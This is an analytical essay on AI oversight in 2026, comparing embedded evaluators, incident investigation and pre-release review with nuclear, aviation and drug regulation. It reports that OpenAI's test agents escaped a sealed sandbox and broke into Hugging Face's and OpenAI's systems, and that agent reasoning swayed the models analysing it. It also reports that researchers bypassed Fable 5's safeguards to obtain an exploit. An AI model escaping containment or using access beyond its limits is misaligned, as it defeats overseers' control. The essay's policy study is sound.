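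Bhardwaj proposes that companies evaluate one another's models before release, with the state as a "background enforcer". He reports that Elon Musk has suggested peer review before advanced models are released, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has outlined a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision.

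### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed evaluators. Victor considers the evaluators' job similar to INPO's, but thinks they lack the independence the job needs. AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate their terms, whereas a power company cannot choose which organisation reviews its plant.

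The case for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that much of the danger arises before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not undermine its argument.

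On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. The terms had been in dispute. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, before Anthropic became more open. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named the organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

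| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
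| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must know before anyone else has a substantive conversation with Apollo | Only with researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can dispute the removals publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain their effect | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish no results about internal-only models |

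Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners American regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can penalise the bank, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with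 the companies they assess.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and said that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

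The most restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to the agreement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has some reason for this, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong, but the company would often rather not confirm the remarks an evaluator most needs. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise.

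Even when inspectors have generous access, the public may be unable to check their findings. On 5 November METR published a separate study, begun before the embedding agreement, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

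His reason is serious, and INPO faced a similar problem. It keeps its reports from the public but lets other operators learn from them and the NRC read them. An AI company will not want its rivals to see this kind of evidence, but it could send the unredacted version to a government agency. Transluce's unredacted findings will instead go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation, which is a weaker substitute for a government agency.

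### Investigation without blame

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident, determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Its investigators take control of the wreckage and flight recorders and can demand documents and testimony. They ask the manufacturer and the airline for technical experts, who know the aircraft best, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause.

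International aviation rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. American law also bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in a suit for damages, although they can use many of the underlying facts. Airlines still pay for accidents, but in a separate proceeding. People have less to fear from telling investigators the truth if the report will not be used to prosecute or sue them.

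In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that its final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations. One contributing cause was that the FAA had not acted on earlier recommendations about avoiding collisions, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations, so their effect depends on the agencies that receive them and on Congress.

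Aviation also collects reports from people who nearly had an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had never heard about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

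In response, the FAA funded a confidential reporting system and asked NASA to run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days generally escapes a penalty even if the FAA learns of the breach another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976.

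### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how AI companies handle such events without these arrangements. To measure the hacking abilities of groups of AI agents, OpenAI had given them tasks in a test area that was supposed to be sealed, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out, broke into Hugging Face's systems and also gained access to some of OpenAI's own. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Like the Davis-Besse incident, the signals in May were a warning that did no great harm by itself, and OpenAI did not have to tell anyone outside the company about them.

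OpenAI invited three researchers from AI safety nonprofits to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report, OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices from 29 July, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They could read the agents' records only on the premises, and OpenAI limited their inquiry to the week of the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the researchers learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

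In late August METR published a 91-page report on that week, and OpenAI published a 38-page report on the whole two months. METR's report was the most detailed public account, but the outside researchers had not been allowed to examine the agents' access to OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this access was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

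The researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they used AI models for much of the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the reasoning of the agents under study often swayed these models. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, complained that the models' output was often wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

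An investigation like the NTSB's would have differed most in who set its limits. The investigators could have traced events back to May and into OpenAI's own systems, kept copies of the records, and taken a year if needed. They could have interviewed the team that noticed the early escapes and asked who else knew. They could also have addressed recommendations to Hugging Face and other AI companies, and published the replies. METR's researchers acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on good relations with companies, whereas the NTSB does not need a company's goodwill to investigate it again.

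More power would not have solved every problem, because nobody can yet take a model apart to find out why it broke a rule, as an engineer can with a stuck valve. Soon after the break-in became public, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, looking for the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder. METR would ideally have independent researchers do or at least review this work. The science of explaining model behaviour is much younger than metallurgy, so early investigations may often end without an established cause. They could still identify the ordinary human failures of monitoring and management.

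Reporting would have to be compulsory for the most serious incidents, as it is for aircraft accidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, complained that he could not know whether the July incident was unprecedented, because companies report such events voluntarily. NASA's approach of offering confidentiality to people who come forward might suit less serious incidents.

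AI companies currently have reason to expect blame after an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state may well be right to sue, but if every incident a company records can become evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to record fewer. Aviation still allows lawsuits, but deals with this problem by keeping accident investigations separate from the courts.

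### International inspection

On 17 September Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on common standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Each government then enforces them on its own airlines. The agency audits governments but cannot ground an aircraft. Countries comply largely because their airlines want to land abroad. Access to foreign customers might give AI companies a similar motive, though a model that runs on a private computer can be used in a country without its government's permission.

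Alan Tan, who studies aviation law at the National University of Singapore, sees a more basic difference. He said nobody disputes that aircraft need rigorous safety, but countries disagree on how much priority AI safety deserves.

Bengio told Transformer that each country has a rational interest in an agreement on AI, because it wants the others to follow rules and will accept some itself in return. He said the management of nuclear risks came about in this way. His argument explains why rivals might sign a treaty, but not how each would know that the other was keeping it.

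Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which dates from 1957, check a plant's books with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 120 kg and ends with 372 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. This kind of accounting can't detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. Inspectors could count AI chips instead, but they would learn only how much computing a country can do, not what it uses the chips for.

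Governments also started with far more control over nuclear technology than they have over AI. The American government built the first reactors and bombs, and it owned all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium until 1964. Private companies build the leading AI models, so officials negotiating a treaty would depend on those companies for much of their knowledge. This objection is weaker against a body like INPO, whose members were also mostly private companies.

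The hardest obstacle is that rival powers distrust inspection. Under the 1972 nuclear arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count each other's missile launchers, because the Soviet government would not accept inspectors on its territory. It accepted them in a 1987 treaty. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show what the computers inside are training. Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could overtake the United States, and China has warned against "fearmongering".

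Countries that refuse inspectors may still agree to exchange warnings. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators, including Soviet ones, founded an association modelled partly on INPO. Its members now review one another's reactors almost everywhere.

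## Delay, capture and political control

Peer reviews and accident investigations let a company sell its product while others look for problems with it. A rule that makes the company wait for permission is a heavier burden. Critics object that such rules keep useful products from people who need them, that large firms use them against smaller rivals, and that politicians abuse them. Drug and nuclear regulators have faced these complaints for decades. AI provided a small test of them in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take its best models off the market for almost three weeks.

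### Late medicines

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that the loss of good drugs outweighed the savings on useless ones, and that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines. Part of the fall probably had other causes. Henry Grabowski and two colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where companies did not yet have to prove effectiveness.

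William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called the delay in American drug approvals the "drug lag". He estimated that the heart drug practolol, a beta-blocker already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s British doctors found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell was still right about beta-blockers as a class, because others gave the same benefit without that damage, and Americans waited years longer for them than Europeans did.

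Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more staff, in return for meeting review deadlines. The typical review of a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found unsafe had lost them at most 56,000. But the deadlines may have led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data.

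### Expensive reactors

American nuclear plants finished in the 1980s cost several times as much, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that changing regulations had quadrupled the cost. By his figures, a plant of a given size needed 41% more steel and 27% more concrete at the end of the 1970s than at the start. Worse, whenever a requirement changed during construction, owners had to tear out and rebuild finished work while paying interest on their loans.

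Later researchers gave regulation a smaller share of the blame. In 2020, Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues calculated that more than half of the increase in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervision, rather than from reactor hardware. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of the containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Their result does not rule out NRC rules as a cause of the soft costs, since supervisors spend some of their time proving compliance.

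Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that construction costs had fallen in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar designs under its own safety regulator. Jonathan Koomey and others replied that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC approved the design and issued the licence before the main construction began, to avoid the problems of the 1970s. The two new reactors were still finished about seven years late and cost more than $35 billion, instead of the expected $14 billion or so.

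There is no agreed figure for regulation's share, though Cohen's point about rules changing partway through construction has held up better than his total. This matters because a country that builds fewer reactors usually burns more coal and gas. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

### What a delay would cost in AI

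David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, expects similar delays in AI. According to Fortune (2026), he said the kind of agency Amodei wants would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would "create long queues" of models.

The length of a queue depends on the number of applicants and reviewers. If ten companies each released six important models a year and each review took 30 days, an agency would conduct 60 reviews a year, about the number of new drugs the FDA approves, with about five under way at any time. A competent agency could manage that, but it would need well-paid staff, and the FDA's history suggests that Congress may take decades to fund them.

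Drug trials take years because a disease takes years to run its course, while most tests of an AI model take days or weeks. People waiting for a new AI model can also keep using the previous one, whereas a patient waiting for the first treatment for a disease has none. A fixed delay does not add up from one model to the next, so if every release comes a month late, users stay one month behind. The delays would add up if the rules also kept a developer's own engineers from using the new model, because that would slow work on the next one.

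A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $100 million a day more to its users than the old one. A 30-day review then costs $3 billion. If the disaster that the review might prevent would do $1 trillion of damage, the review pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points:

$3 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.003.

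For a $50 billion disaster, it would have to lower the chance by 6 percentage points. In 2019 the economist Andrew Lo and two colleagues weighed drug trials in a similar way and concluded that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept roughly a 25% risk of approving a useless drug rather than the usual 2.5%. The right amount of caution depends on what people lose by waiting, so a single rule for every drug or every AI model will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

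Delay has one benefit in AI that it lacks in medicine. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a month's head start lets the software's owners fix them before attackers get the same help. But a month's delay for American companies also gives Chinese ones a month to catch up, a drawback that drug regulators rarely consider. I would not give the most weight to either consideration.

### Who gains from the rules

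In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American aviation was a good example. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. Congress then abolished these controls but kept the FAA's safety certification. The Board could shut out a newcomer simply by finding that the market had enough airlines, a power that a safety agency lacks.

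A safety rule can favour big firms because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. A $20 million outside audit, for example, would equal 4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.04% for one that takes in $50 billion.

Critics have aimed this charge at Anthropic in particular. In November 2025 the company reported a cyberattack carried out with AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the warning a way to manipulate legislators into limiting open-source models, and told a senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2025). In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui make the charge more carefully. They point out that Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing under its own policy, so a law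 requiring everyone to test would cost it little, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face a large new expense. They add that a reputation for safety helps a company that is preparing to go public.

The exemption for smaller companies in Anthropic's framework addresses part of this concern, but not LeCun's worry about open models. Meta is too big to be exempt, and a developer that publishes its weights will find it harder to satisfy an evaluator than one that can switch its model off. If large companies stopped publishing weights, the small firms that build on them would be harmed even though the law didn't cover them.

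One answer to the charge is that a slowdown would cost the leading firms money. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that only days after filing to go public, Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, suggested slowing down the technology that earns its income, if its peers agreed and somebody could enforce the deal. That condition weakens the answer, since a company loses much less when its rivals slow down too, and members of a cartel can even profit by holding back together. But AI companies have borrowed and spent heavily expecting fast growth, so a long slowdown would probably hurt them.

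The charge also does not apply to advocates who have no company to protect. In April 2026 Bengio called for a body similar to the FDA to oversee advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). Whether his proposal would entrench big firms depends on who would have to comply and what it would cost them, not on his motives.

Firms can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules. After the 737 MAX crashes, critics alleged that Boeing had done this to the FAA. Capture may be the greater danger for AI, since the companies know much more about their models than any official does.

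### Permission as a weapon

In 2011 FDA staff concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled them. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the agency to lift the age limit. The FDA's procedures did not prevent political interference, but they produced a written scientific finding that a court could compare with the secretary's decision.

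An AI model is a more tempting target for political interference than a contraceptive, because it answers questions about politics. An official who can block its release can also hint at which answers would speed approval. American courts are suspicious of any requirement to get permission before publishing. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board must go to court quickly and bear the burden of proof. Courts have not settled how far this protects AI models. If it does, the government could not place the whole burden of proof on the developer, as it does with drug makers.

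Officials can already punish an AI company in other ways. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain after a dispute about safeguards on the military's use of AI, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14 (BGR Group, *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026*, 2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

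*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, covers only the danger of cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials and using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may also help to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

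The whole procedure is voluntary. The order bars reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and gives no power to refuse a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

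Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August and went through it with selected companies at the White House three days later. They have not published it, so what the public knows comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't define either of those criteria. While officials from several agencies review a model, its developer keeps it in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access covers internal use, which most rules about release ignore. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials asked for models that are almost ready to launch, so an engineer could have used an earlier version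 for months before the review.

The order does little harm through delay, since 30 days is short and a company can refuse. There is more evidence of capture. Companies received a draft and sent back changes, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the discussions. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials at the August meeting did not let anyone photograph or scan the final text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 groups from left and right have asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest companies. The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the review procedure.

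Excluding open models from the review could help or hurt their makers. Escaping the review might help them catch up, but Nolan also reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also means that the review doesn't cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

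On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

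These details come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had a strong interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, attackers could still get almost all the same abilities elsewhere despite the controls. Alex Stamos, a security expert, argued for lifting the ban in an interview with Tech Policy Press. He also thought Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by presenting Mythos as far beyond every other model.

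The officials had some reason for alarm. Fable 5's safety depended on the safeguards that separated it from Mythos 5, and on 12 June they could not be sure how much a bypass would reveal. Regulators sometimes have to act before they are sure, and the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX shows the danger of waiting. But the officials had no rule for deciding when a bypass is serious. Anthropic says that neither companies nor governments have an agreed standard for this, and it has proposed one that scores how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily attackers can use it and how easily they can find it.

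The interruption also hindered defenders, because the partners who lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks were using it to find and repair flaws. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

### Worse than an FDA, or too weak

Ten days after signing an order that disclaims any licensing power, the government in effect took a model off the market, then approved its return. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

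The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, dislikes the FDA's approach and thinks it wrong for AI, but argues that this system is worse. The FDA follows procedures set by Congress, makes technical decisions about specific risks, and gives reasons that a company can contest. In Anthropic's case, Cato says, the government relied on verbal evidence, published no expert evaluation, and used a power that nobody in the industry had expected. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiation. Cato concludes that the system is licensing in disguise and wants Congress to replace it with a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

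Cato's criticism of the procedure is strong. The main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company in Anthropic's position has little legal recourse. Cato is less convincing when it says that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The controls hit Anthropic even though it had been working with the government for weeks, so the episode is better evidence that cooperating doesn't protect a company than that refusing leads to retaliation. Cato also gives the FDA too much credit when it says the agency's process guarantees due process, as the Plan B case shows.

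Emma Hatheway made the opposite criticism a month before Trump signed the order. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), she argued that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a review cannot be independent if it is designed with the companies it examines. She wanted universities and nonprofits to test models before and after release, using their own computers and funding, and to publish the results. Such testers would find more, but they could not stop a release either without a regulator behind them.

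The two criticisms are compatible because the United States has the two parts of approval regulation in separate policies. The order provides for tests but gives the government no power to refuse approval, while the export controls let it refuse without requiring a test. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan quotes her. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has called the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan and Thierer disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both object to regulating it in private.

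### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, October 2026). The main binding rules for frontier models come from the European Union and a few US states.

| | Main duties for frontier developers | Position in December 2026 | Permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, and the Commission can impose fines | No |
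| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York | Publish safety policies, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| Illinois | Safety transparency, yearly independent audits | Audits begin in 2028 | No |
| US government | None under the June order | Voluntary review | No |

The EU comes closest to having a regulator with real power over AI. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers resemble the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, but the Commission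 lacks the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until it is approved. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. As under Biden's order, an alarming result does not by itself block a release, though the developer must follow its own published framework. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and moved closer to California's law. In Illinois, auditors visit only once a year, so they cannot decide on models that a company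 releases every few months.

The promises in Trump's accord with the leading AI companies are not legally binding. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. In Congress, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. Until a bill passes, the strongest American power over a frontier model remains the one the government used on 12 June, and the government has published no rule on when it will use that power again.
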